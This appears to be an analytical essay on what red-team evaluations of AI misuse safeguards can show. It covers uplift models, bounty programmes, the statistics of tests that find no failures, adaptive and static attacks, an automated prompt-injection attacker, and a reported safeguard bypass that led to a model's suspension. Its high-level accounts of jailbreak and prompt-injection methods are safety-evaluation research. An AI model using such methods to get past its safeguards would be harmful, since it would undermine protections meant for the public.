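Even $14,200 is less than half of the $30,000 that a novice in the uplift model might have. The $14,200 is only a lower bound, so the true cost could be far higher, but the test doesn't show that a novice couldn't afford a search. However, the figures are for searches with FAR.AI's own toolkit, which a novice would not have.

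The same test suggests how much skill matters. Of the 500 combinations that experts chose, 385 (77%) were universal for Grok 4.5, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. Someone choosing at random would therefore need about 12 times as many tries as an expert on Grok 4.5 and 26 times as many on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The skilled attackers in the worked example were only eight times faster than the unskilled ones, so that gap was not unreasonably large. But these were the two weaker systems, and the experts' combinations failed on the other two, as the random ones did, so the ratios may not apply to stronger safeguards.

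### The six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their equations:

1. Novices can cause large-scale harm only by spending at least two weeks on an attempt.
2. A fixed number of attempts occur each year, spread evenly over time.
3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
4. The assistant affects risk only through the time that an attempt takes.
5. Novices make the same requests as they would to an unguarded assistant, in the same order, and spend more time on evasion.
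6. Novices aim to get a fixed number of requests answered per day, and gain little from any more.

Several of these hold the population of people attempting misuse fixed. The second fixes its size, and the fifth and sixth fix how its members behave. The definition of a novice, which is not on the list, fixes their skill and money, and the experts' choice of f_T fixes their persistence.

The paper defends its assumptions as ones "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative". A conservative estimate is one whose errors make the risk look too high. This is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty, but how well it works depends on which feature of the population changes.

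### More attempts

The model uses the same number of attempts, a, with and without the assistant. A developer can allow for more attempts by using a high value of a, but if the assistant attracts people who would not otherwise have tried, the model underestimates the uplift even when a is correct.

For example, suppose there would be 10 attempts a year without the assistant, each with a 2% chance of success, and 20 with it, each with a 5% chance. Expected successes rise from 0.2 to 1, an uplift of 0.8. Setting a = 20 in the model gives an uplift of only 0.6, because the model assumes the ten extra attempts would have happened anyway. The developer would have to set a to about 27 to get 0.8.

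Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They also multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, but they let all three differ with and without AI. The difficulty is finding the numbers. They describe their own values as illustrative and say their evidence is weakest on how much a model's release conditions, such as restricting access to trusted users, change the harm.

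The timing of attempts matters less. *Empirical analysis and statistical modeling of attack processes based on honeypots* looks at decoy computers that record attacks.

This 2007 study found that the times between attacks did not follow the exponential distribution expected of independent attacks occurring at a constant average rate. Uneven timing does not change the expected harm over a year, but a developer that needs a month to respond to a problem could face more harm than expected if many attacks fall in that month. Dependence between attempts does not change the average either, unless one attacker's discovery helps others evade the safeguards faster, in which case E(r) itself is wrong.

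### More persistent or more skilled attackers

A developer can allow for persistence by assuming that people invest more time. This raises the estimated risk both with and without the assistant, and the uplift is the difference between the two. If attempters in the worked example had a 0.1% daily chance of success without AI, the uplift with c = 4 would grow until the mean investment reached about 700 days and then shrink. The conservative choice is therefore the plausible mean investment that gives the largest uplift, which the developer has to find by trying a range of values.

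Skill is harder to account for because it changes several inputs at once. Skilled attackers evade safeguards faster, but a developer can allow for this by hiring testers who are better than the expected attackers. Skilled attackers also make better use of the answers, which raises p_pre, and they may need less than two weeks, contrary to the first assumption. They can also do more without AI, which exposes a flaw in the equation for p_post.

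The equation assumes that attempters keep using the assistant however slow the safeguards make it. Suppose trained people have a 0.4% daily chance of success without AI and a mean investment of 20 days. They would succeed 7.4% of the time on their own, but the equation with c = 4 gives them 3.8%. In reality they would stop using the assistant, and the uplift would be about zero instead of minus 3.6 points. In a population split equally between these people and the original novices, this error would lower the average uplift from 1.9 points to 0.1. A developer can prevent it by never letting p_post fall below p_none. Even then, the estimate may be too low, since people can use the assistant for some steps and do without it for others.

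The fourth assumption is also less plausible for more skilled attackers, because skill can change how much damage a successful attack does. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the research organisation GovAI, models attackers' capability, their willingness and the resulting damage separately. When the cybersecurity experts and forecasters surveyed for the paper supposed that the ability to develop elite exploits had become widely available, their median estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold.

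The damage term can dominate the result even when only lone attackers are involved. Another GovAI report, *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers AI that helps more science graduates make pathogens and also helps them plan attacks. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing the deaths by the increase in probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. If a new group of attackers would cause twice as many, the expected harm doubles, even if the group is no larger and no better at evading safeguards. A developer can set D high to allow for this, but the uplift model uses the same D with and without the assistant. D should be higher with the assistant if it improves the attack plan as well as the speed.

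### More money and different requests

A well-funded group can save time by hiring people or buying a jailbreak. The hypothetical developer in the paper buys jailbreaks on black markets when their price falls below what a novice might conceivably spend. This rule is sensible when attempters have under $30,000. But if attempters with $100,000 arrive, they could afford a $50,000 jailbreak that the developer would not buy under this rule. The developer could keep its estimate conservative by treating such a purchase as a very short evasion time, but it would first have to know that these buyers exist.

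The fifth assumption is easier to defend. Real attackers might reorder their requests to get the easiest ones answered first, so the test lets testers take requests in any order. Testers can also skip the hard ones, which an attacker who needs every answer cannot do. But this helps only if the set of requests includes what a new group would ask. If attackers pursue a different route to harm, the safeguards may cover it poorly. AISI found that jailbreaks were often much easier to find outside biological misuse, even for the same model.

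For the sixth assumption, Clymer and colleagues recommend using an upper limit on the number of requests per day that could help a novice. Such a limit makes more sense for someone who asks questions and then goes to a laboratory than for someone who sets an AI agent to work on a network. In the test that Help Net Security reported, the newer model's median successful run used 73.1 million tokens, cost $168 and took less than a day, far short of the two weeks in the first assumption. The test had no human defenders and a narrow goal, so it doesn't show that one person could cause large-scale harm in a day. But Clymer and colleagues say that their method suits slow projects with many requests, and that they have no answer yet for harms that happen quickly.

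### The price of being conservative

A developer could guard against all these changes by assuming the worst about everyone, but it could then greatly overestimate the risk. In the mixed population above, 9.2% of attempts succeed despite the safeguards. Applying the persistent, skilled group's figures to everyone would put that rate at 57%, more than six times too high. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations this cautious risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily.

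Running the model separately for each group and adding up the results would be more accurate, but it requires estimates of how many people are in each group and how often they try. Nine cybersecurity experts gave two rounds of estimates for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks*, with a discussion in between, and their answers varied especially widely on the number of attackers, the number of attempts each would make per year and the damage they would do.

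## What a fixed red team can and cannot show

Developers need to know the mix of real attempters to reweight a red team's results, and how long those attempters persist to use the uplift model. They rarely know either. They can partly get around this by recruiting testers who are better than the real attempters at defeating safeguards. If the safeguard stops those testers 98% of the time, it should stop weaker attempters at least that often, whatever their mix.

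Clymer and colleagues make this upper-bound argument part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. Their hypothetical developer claims that its testers are on average more competent than novices attempting misuse, have at least the same resources, and have good reasons to try hard. It also promises not to train its safeguards on the testers' queries, except to patch a jailbreak they find.

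When these conditions hold, the test gives an upper bound on how often people attempting misuse succeed against the safeguard. It doesn't give the relative reduction in their success rate, which also depends on how often the same people would succeed without the safeguard.

Even if testers succeed more often than attempters on average, some attempters may succeed far more often than the testers. Suppose every tester succeeds 5% of the time, while 1% of attempters succeed 60% of the time and the rest succeed 0.1% of the time. The attempters' average is 0.7%, so the testers' 5% is a valid upper bound on the attempters' overall success rate, but not on that of the best attempters. Among 1,000 attempters, the ten best would account for six of the seven expected successes.

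### Where the conditions can fail

Clymer and colleagues recommend two groups of testers, contractors with a record of evading safeguards and members of the public who take part in a bounty programme. They want a diverse set of testers who will explore many approaches, and they suggest dismissing contractors who do much worse than the others, to keep the rest motivated. These aims can conflict, because someone with an unusual approach may fail for weeks before finding something that nobody else would. A record of evading safeguards also doesn't guarantee knowledge of chemistry or biology, which someone attempting misuse may need to recognise a useful answer.

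Employees who own shares in the developer may not want to delay a release, so Clymer and colleagues exclude anyone with such an interest. They pay contractors a flat wage plus a bonus for results, and bounty participants only for results.

Even a well-paid tester may stop too early, as happened in Anthropic's public demo in February 2025. Graders counted the correct details in each answer, and testers could move to the next question once they reached a passing score. On seven of the eight questions, the average passing answer beat the threshold by less than one point, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company's case for its protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Over all eight, these answers scored about 39 points, compared with 56 for a model without safeguards. Anthropic attributes much of the difference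 to testers moving on as soon as they passed. Someone attempting real misuse would have reason to keep going.

The size of the reward may also affect who takes part. Anthropic's later bounty programme paid $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, and the company calculated that the top payment was worth $520 an hour to a skilled tester who needed 50 hours. But most testers find nothing. In the demo, testers spent about 925 hours in total for each person who answered all eight questions. At that rate, the top payment would be worth about $28 an hour. This estimate is rough because the bounty covered a different system, but it suggests that the programme might not attract people with well-paid alternatives. Anthropic planned to watch for signs that jailbreaks were selling for more than it paid.

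Testers often have some advantages in access over people attempting misuse. Clymer and colleagues would give testers the internet, other AI models, a cash budget and any published description of the safeguards. They would also let testers submit answers repeatedly and see each score, whereas nobody scores a real attempter's answers. This feedback seems to have mattered a lot in Anthropic's demo, where testers needed at least 40 rounds of it to pass the sixth question.

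In other respects, testers have less access. They can't break the law, so Clymer and colleagues use expert judgement to allow for illegal ways of getting around account bans. Testers also usually attack one company's system, while someone attempting misuse can try another company's after a refusal. The system testers attack may also differ from the one the public gets. Anthropic warned in 2025 that the classifiers in its products were smaller than those in the demo and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, so they might be less robust.

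The rule against training on testers' queries is meant to prevent overfitting, where a safeguard gets better at stopping those testers but not anyone else. Such training can have a large effect. In one experiment, Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from its earlier red-teaming into two halves by date and trained a classifier on machine-generated variations of the earlier half. The success rate of prompts in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%.

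This is good evidence that Anthropic can respond quickly to a known group of attackers. It is weaker evidence about new attackers, because both halves came from the same red-teaming exercise and may include the same people repeating their own ideas. Training on attacks from half the testers and measuring how often the other half succeed would be a stricter test, though it would still leave out people unlike any of the testers.

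Patches protect the public, so a developer can't stop patching just to keep its measurements clean. Clymer and colleagues therefore allow patching during the test, on a schedule meant to match deployment. In addition to its daily updates, the developer patches whenever a tester gets three requests answered, because its experts judge that a novice wouldn't benefit from more than three answers a day.

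### How long experts take

The upper-bound argument can also apply to time. If skilled testers need 50 hours to find a universal jailbreak, novices should need at least that long.

In Anthropic's demo, the four people who answered all eight questions took an average of 50 hours, and each took at least 33. The other 335 participants spent an average of about 10 hours, if the estimate of 3,700 hours in total is right. Some of them might have succeeded had they continued, so the demo's success rate of about 1% could be far too low for people who persist. The rate among everyone who tried would be lower than 1%, because the 339 participants counted had all already got past the classifiers on the first question.

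More recent expert times are shorter, ranging from an average of 27 hours for Cunningham and colleagues' testers to six or seven hours for the AI Security Institute. The systems, subjects and teams differ, so these figures don't show that safeguards are getting weaker.

Under a strict reading of the argument, such times guarantee only a small reduction in successful misuse. If experts take 7 hours to find a jailbreak, attempters lose at least about one working day. If they only have to find the jailbreak once, as in the previous section's example, that delay cuts success by about 5% among people willing to spend 20 days on average. A 50-hour expert time would cut it by about 27%. The real reduction for novices is probably much larger, since they should take longer than experts. Hiring better testers therefore makes the ceiling on success more likely to hold, but also moves it further from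 the real success rate of novices.

### Tests with novices

Developers can avoid this problem by testing novices directly. In a small trial it reported in May 2025, Anthropic recruited 24 people with STEM backgrounds but no experience in biology and gave them up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight could use only internet search, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a guarded model plus a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them.

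The group with the jailbreak did no better than the group with only internet search, even though Anthropic gave the jailbreak group an extra day because of technical problems. The group with the model without safeguards did significantly better than both. In this trial, the jailbreak an expert had found was of little use to novices, apparently because it made the model's answers worse.

With eight people per group, however, a difference would have to be very large, about 1.5 standard deviations, for a standard statistical test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The jailbreak could have helped quite a lot without the trial detecting it. Anthropic also warned against assuming that other jailbreaks degrade answers as much as this one did, and the AI Security Institute's jailbreaks did not.

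A larger study of novices is much less reassuring about safeguards. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave computer-based biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper reports that 89.6% of participants with access gave "no indication of difficulty overcoming safeguards", and concludes that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use.

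That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Zhang and colleagues got the percentage by having a language model label the participants' written comments. The prompts for those comments asked about moments when the model was unhelpful or frustrating, but none mentioned safeguards, so someone who met a refusal and didn't write about it would count as having no difficulty. The labelling also looks unreliable. It marked 25% of participants with access to language models as mentioning a model's refusal, but also 22% of the control group, who were not allowed to use the models. The percentages also don't fit a group of 57, but they do fit 69 out of 77, so the study may have counted some people more than once.

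The problems may not have triggered many safeguards. One of the eight sets was the Virology Capabilities Test, which leaves out some clearly hazardous information. Anthropic's new classifiers blocked only 72% of its questions in 2025, and the company didn't aim to block them all. Only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, the one model in the study that Anthropic had released with its stricter protections.

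The study does show why a test of one company's safeguards may not reveal the most help a person could get from AI models. When Zhang and colleagues ran four models without human participants on the longest virology task, two refused most or all of the requests. Participants could switch between models from several companies, so a refusal from one was only a small obstacle. They were novices in biology, but some had experience evaluating language models, and the paper describes participants as ranging up to expert red-teamers.

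Getting answers from a model is also different from succeeding in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which novices attempted biology tasks in a physical laboratory. Participants who used language models more were no more likely to succeed at one of the main tasks. Red-team results may therefore overstate the harm that follows when a safeguard fails, at least for novices.

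### From individual testers to a population

Even if we knew the exact upper limit on each person's chance of success, the chance that at least one person succeeds would still grow with the number of people trying. If N people search independently and each has a 0.1% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^N.

| Number of searchers | Chance that at least one succeeds |
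|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

A red team of 100 people would probably find nothing, yet a public of 10,000 equally skilled people would almost certainly find something. When success is rare, the expected number of successes is roughly the number of people searching multiplied by each person's chance of success. The red team's result can therefore bound the public's only if its members are at least 100 times as likely to succeed as a typical member of the public.

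The relevant population also includes people who don't intend harm. Clymer and colleagues point out that such people may find universal jailbreaks and share them. A developer could be right that only 50 dangerous people are trying to misuse its system and still need to consider the thousands who attack it for fun or prestige.

The calculation assumes that searchers succeed independently, which could make the risk look too high. They may all be trying the same well-known ideas, or the system may have no universal weakness to find. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no weakness exists and a 50% chance that each searcher has a 0.2% chance of finding one. The average chance per person is still 0.1%, and at least one of 100 searchers still succeeds about 9% of the time, but at least one of 10,000 succeeds only about 50% of the time. A small test can't distinguish this case well from one with independent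 searchers, because the results for 100 people would be nearly the same.

A developer might also find and fix a jailbreak before anyone has used it for long. In 2025, Anthropic argued that a lone attempter was unlikely to discover one well before bounty participants and other searchers did. It expected highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Even if that forecast is right, an attempter would not necessarily lose 80% to 90% of the benefit, because they could save up questions and ask them all when a jailbreak appears. Anthropic would reply that novices need continuing advice, and that a jailbreak still takes work to apply. Testers in the demo who had already answered seven questions needed at least three more hours for the eighth.

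### Forecasting from a small test

Developers can sometimes estimate the effect of more queries without running a larger test. A model can give different answers to the same query, so a query that fails once may still have a small chance of working on another try. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the query's elicitation probability, and uses the highest values in a small set of queries to predict the highest value in a much larger set.

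Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. The method assumes that −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. For example, suppose the best query in 100 works once in a million tries and the best in 1,000 works once in 10,000. Then −log₁₀ Q(n) has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If this pattern continues, the best query in 10,000 will work about once in 465 tries, and the best in 100,000 about once in 60. A developer that tested only 1,000 queries might never see a failure that would be fairly easy to produce at a larger scale.

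Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using a language model to write 100,000 queries for each substance. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were that close. Forecasts that are too low are the more dangerous kind of error, and these occurred only 34% of the time.

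A forecast that may be off by a factor of ten is imprecise, but it is far better than assuming that a system with no failures in a small test will have none in deployment. Most of the experiments measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, because this takes much less work than judging whole answers. In a smaller experiment with whole answers, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the best query would succeed on more than half of attempts.

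The method covers only an increase in the number of queries. Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source, and that attackers don't adjust their queries in response to the model. They acknowledge that real attackers may adjust theirs. The forecasts therefore can't account for a new type of attacker whose queries are better than anything in the test. The forecasts are also for Claude models from 2024, so the 86% may not apply to current systems with several layers of safeguards.

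### How little a clean result proves

When no attack in a test succeeds, the strength of that evidence for safety depends on how often attacks would succeed if the system were unsafe. Bandana Kaur of the security company APIsec calculates this in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, which she wrote alone. The mathematics is standard and easy to check, but the harm rates she uses are assumptions.

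Suppose a system produces harmful output either 0.1% of the time or 0.05% of the time, and a developer runs 520 independent test prompts without a single harmful answer. The likelihood ratio compares how probable this clean result is under the two rates:

(0.999 / 0.9995)^520 = 0.77

A ratio of 1 would mean that the test had provided no evidence. Someone who gave the higher rate a 50% probability before the test would now give it about 44%. A single harmful answer would have been somewhat more informative, with a ratio of 1.54 in favour of the higher rate.

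The same 520 prompts are much more useful when failures are common. If the failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a run with no failures is 0.07 times as likely at the higher rate, so the probability of that rate falls from 50% to about 7%. To shift the odds between rates of 0.1% and 0.05% tenfold, a developer would need 4,602 prompts with no failures, or about 46,000 if both rates were ten times lower. Fixed prompt sets are therefore reasonable for measuring common failures but not for ruling out rare ones.

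A test with no failures still gives an upper limit on the failure rate. If none of 520 independent prompts produces a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate on prompts of the same kind is below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174.

This limit is much weaker when each trial is a person rather than a query. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred queries, each based on the last response, has carried out one trial. By that count, Anthropic's first bounty had at most 183 trials, one for each active tester. Finding no universal jailbreak in 183 trials gives a 95% upper limit of 1.6% on the share of similar people who could find one with similar effort. In a population of 10,000 such people, that limit would allow for about 160 who could.

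By the same arithmetic, a developer would need about 580,000 testers, all of them unsuccessful, to be 95% confident that there was less than a 5% chance of any of 10,000 similar people finding a universal jailbreak. If each tester were 100 times as likely to succeed as a typical member of the public, about 5,800 would be enough, but no company is likely to recruit that many experts.

Skilled testers can provide better evidence on a different question, whether the safeguard is strong or weak. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a red-team campaign breaks a weak system 90% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails, the probability that the system is weak falls from 50% to 10%. But if the campaign would break the strong system 85% of the time, its failure lowers that probability only to 40%. Developers therefore need to know how often the same team breaks a system known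 to be weak and how often it breaks an acceptable one. Kaur says that companies almost never report the first rate and expects the second to be even harder to estimate. If a team breaks nearly every system, how long it takes may be more informative than whether it succeeds.

Similar test prompts also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each group of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Before its 2025 release, Anthropic applied known jailbreak methods to 25 biology questions to make about 10,000 test prompts, or about 400 per question, and its classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. If results for the same question had a correlation of only 0.1, the 10,000 prompts would provide about as much information as 244 independent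 ones. The true correlation could be higher or lower, and results for prompts that share a jailbreak method may be correlated too.

These calculations apply only to attacks like those in the test. If real attackers use prompts that the test left out, their success rate could be high no matter how many test attacks failed. To see whether test prompts differ from real ones, Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from a collection of chatbot conversations. On two measures of text similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as much as they resembled the real queries.

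This shows that the test prompts are unlike ordinary use, as expected of prompts designed to be harmful. They could still be very similar to what real attackers send. Kaur acknowledges this and says that checking would require a large collection of real attacks, which she believes is not publicly available. Developers could make the comparison privately using their own records of flagged conversations, but those records would leave out attacks that their classifiers failed to detect.

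## What happens when attack methods change

A red team's result can stop applying even if the same people keep attempting misuse, because they can learn new methods that raise their chances of success. For a developer trying to predict harm, this has the same effect as if different people were attempting misuse.

Attack methods also spread, and anyone who copies a universal jailbreak can get past the safeguard about as easily as the expert who found it. Copying it doesn't give them the expert's knowledge of chemistry or computer networks, so their chance of causing harm rises only to what it would be with an unguarded model. It may not rise that far, because a jailbreak can make the model's answers worse, as apparently happened in Anthropic's small trial with novices.

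In the earlier invented example, a safeguard cuts novices' success rate from 10% to 1% and skilled attackers' from 40% to 30%, and 95% of attempters are novices. Suppose some novices now learn a method that makes the safeguard useless against them, while skilled attackers gain nothing from it.

| Novices who have the method | Success without the safeguard | Success with it | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction |
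|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.5% | 2.45% | 79% | 9.05 points |
| 20% | 11.5% | 4.2% | 64% | 7.3 points |
| 50% | 11.5% | 6.7% | 42% | 4.8 points |
| 100% | 11.5% | 11% | 4% | 0.5 points |

When only the mix of attackers changed, the absolute reduction stayed between 9 and 10 points. Here both measures fall sharply. Reweighting the red team's results can't correct for this, because the mix is still 95% novices and the test included no novices who had the method.

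### Static and adaptive tests

A static test runs the same set of attacks against every safeguard, so it covers only methods that already exist. In an adaptive test, attackers study the safeguard and change their approach to defeat it.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of test on 12 published defences for language models, ranging from extra instructions in the prompt to retraining the model on examples of attacks. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers used three kinds of automated attack and a public contest with more than 500 participants. They chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence, and checked the successes by hand to rule out any that had only fooled the scoring system. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

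Two of the defences held the success rate of a benchmark's fixed attacks to as little as 1%. But an automated attacker that adapted to the defences succeeded more than 95% of the time against both, and contest participants produced 265 successful attacks on one and 178 on the other.

Nasr and colleagues think a carefully tuned prompt can block a fixed set of attacks without making the model better at resisting others. The attacks that beat the prompt-based defences were of the same types as those that beat the same models undefended. Fixed test sets also tend to contain attacks that worked on an earlier model when published, so the people building a defence may already know what the sets contain.

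A success rate above 90% doesn't predict how often real attempts will succeed, because Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in some settings, full access to the model's internals. They tested whether a defence could be beaten and deliberately did not consider how hard it was to beat. They think a defence should not count as secure if a cluster of processors can beat it in 24 hours. That is a sensible standard for cryptography, but under Clymer and colleagues' uplift model a day of cluster time could matter a lot, because a novice might not be able to afford or organise it. Nasr and colleagues also tested each defence alone, while companies use several together.

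So the study is strong evidence that a near-zero attack success rate on a static test may not hold when the method changes, but weak evidence of what the new rate would be. Results can also differ between sets of fixed attacks, even without an attacker who adapts. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) cites research in which guardrail performance varied drastically with the style of jailbreak, and simple detectors sometimes did as well as the most advanced ones on unfamiliar attacks.

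Newer systems do better against adaptive attackers. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested two Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, using four families of automated attack. Three other models judged every apparent success by majority vote. Both tested models resisted most of the attacks. Static disguises almost never worked, and most of the successes came from attacks refined over repeated tries.

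Adaptive attacks therefore still succeed more often than static ones, but no longer nearly every time. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from better safeguards, because the two studies used different attackers and requests. The later study also had no human attackers, whom Nasr and colleagues considered better than automated methods at finding jailbreaks.

### Training against an automated attacker

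That last judgement may already be out of date. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. On scenarios from a 2025 public contest, the model found working attacks more often than the human contestants had. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that the model would not.

GPT-Red mainly carries out prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email. OpenAI trained it alongside a varied group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when it made a defender follow the planted instructions, and the defender earned one for ignoring them and finishing its original task. GPT-Red could also test an attack on the defender and use the response to revise it before submitting it. As the defenders learned to resist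 one approach, GPT-Red had to find another.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train its GPT-5.6 model, and kept some material back to test whether the resulting robustness would carry over:

- It trained on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested on the stronger half. It also withheld one set of tasks from each area, such as web search, and withheld agentic coding entirely. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of attacks in every one of these tests, and 89% in the best.
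- It set GPT-Red loose on each recent model in scenarios from the 2025 contest, and let it refine its attacks. Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6.
- It replayed the human contestants' attacks. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, once a person had corrected one grading error.

This is good evidence that robustness can transfer to attacks and tasks that a model has not seen, but how far it transfers is harder to judge. The perfect score comes from a static test, in which the contestants had written their attacks for older models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6. The success rate below 4% comes from an adaptive test, but the attacker was GPT-Red, whose attacks GPT-5.6 had trained on. An equally skilled attacker with different methods might do better. However, Wallace and colleagues say real attackers would succeed less often than the adaptive test suggests, because it left out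 the system-level protections that surround a deployed model.

At the low end of the first range, a model could fail on nearly half of the attacks in its hardest withheld test. Some of those failures come from grading errors and ambiguous cases, so the true failure rate is probably lower.

Attacks that work on one model don't always work on others either. In an early version of the training, an attacker faced nine defending models, and the attacks it developed for one often failed when researchers replayed them against the other eight. Someone who copies a jailbreak for one company's model may therefore find that it fails on another's.

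Prompt injection only partly resembles misuse by users. In both cases, an attacker searches for wording that makes a model do something it should refuse. But in misuse the attacker is the user, who controls the whole conversation and can keep rephrasing. In prompt injection the user is the victim, and the person planting instructions in a web page usually controls only a small part of what the model reads.

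The correct response is also easier to define for prompt injection than for misuse by the user. A model can learn to ignore any instruction that arrives in a document, whatever it asks for. It can't ignore its user, so it has to judge whether the request is harmful, and the same question about a software flaw could come from a criminal or from the engineer who has to repair it. Learning to ignore instructions based on where they come from doesn't help with that judgment.

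Some of OpenAI's tests come closer to misuse, because the attack arrives in the user's own message and tries to override the developer's rules. On one hard category of these attacks, robustness rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6, but the rules were mostly simple ones that a program could check, such as never revealing a PIN. OpenAI also trained GPT-Red to elicit harmful answers that models would normally refuse to give, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that it had less training on these jailbreaks and on attacks that develop over several messages. The results support the idea that training against a strong, varied attacker gives robustness beyond the attacks used in training, but they don't measure how much robustness to misuse improves.

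### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave a small group of trusted partners the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5, to defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's own teams spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the release, and none of them found a universal jailbreak.

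Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it shut both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier.

The people involved disagree about how serious the bypass was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. When Anthropic tested other models, many less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company concluded that the bypass had exposed none of the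 abilities that made Mythos 5 dangerous.

Anthropic's explanation depends on how it set the classifiers. It deliberately makes them block many requests that are probably harmless, to be surer of catching the harmful ones, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A bypass can therefore get a blocked request answered without producing anything dangerous. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak and distinguishes it from a narrow harmful jailbreak, which unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and from a universal one. If most bypasses of Fable 5 are minor, an attack success rate that counts every bypass equally would overstate the harm.

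The government's case is harder to assess because it had not published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that officials said the bypass gave Fable 5 the capabilities of Mythos. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model* relays a report that officials also suspected a group linked to China had already used the method. Their evidence is unknown, and Anthropic said officials had never raised the suspicion with the company.

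Some of the dispute had little to do with the bypass. Officials quoted in The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* complained that Anthropic had released Fable 5 without waiting for a government review process that was still being set up. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department could reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models* reports that those commitments included telling the government about malicious activity.

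Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic on the technical question. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. Anthropic did not pay her, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026). According to Fortune (2026), she found the bypass easy but argued that Fable 5's value to people defending computer systems outweighed the risk. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). More than 100 security experts and executives, including Moussouris, signed an open letter arguing that other companies' models could do the same things.

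Their point about other models can be checked, and Anthropic named the models it had tested. The government has published no comparable evidence that the bypass enabled anything new. Based on the public evidence, Anthropic's account of this bypass is more convincing.

The earlier red-teamers had looked for a universal jailbreak, and Amazon's researchers found something much narrower, so both results can be correct. But finding no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours gave the government no way to estimate how soon someone would find a lesser bypass, or how much that bypass would help an attacker.

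### What the 99% figure covers

Anthropic reports that its new classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report "in over 99% of cases". Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but too little detail to help an attacker.

This static result covers one technique, known in advance, and a classifier that Anthropic trained to stop it. Anthropic doesn't report how many attempts the figure is based on, how much their wording varied, or how the classifier performed against people who knew about the change and tried to get around it. The result does show that Anthropic could fix a known problem in under three weeks.

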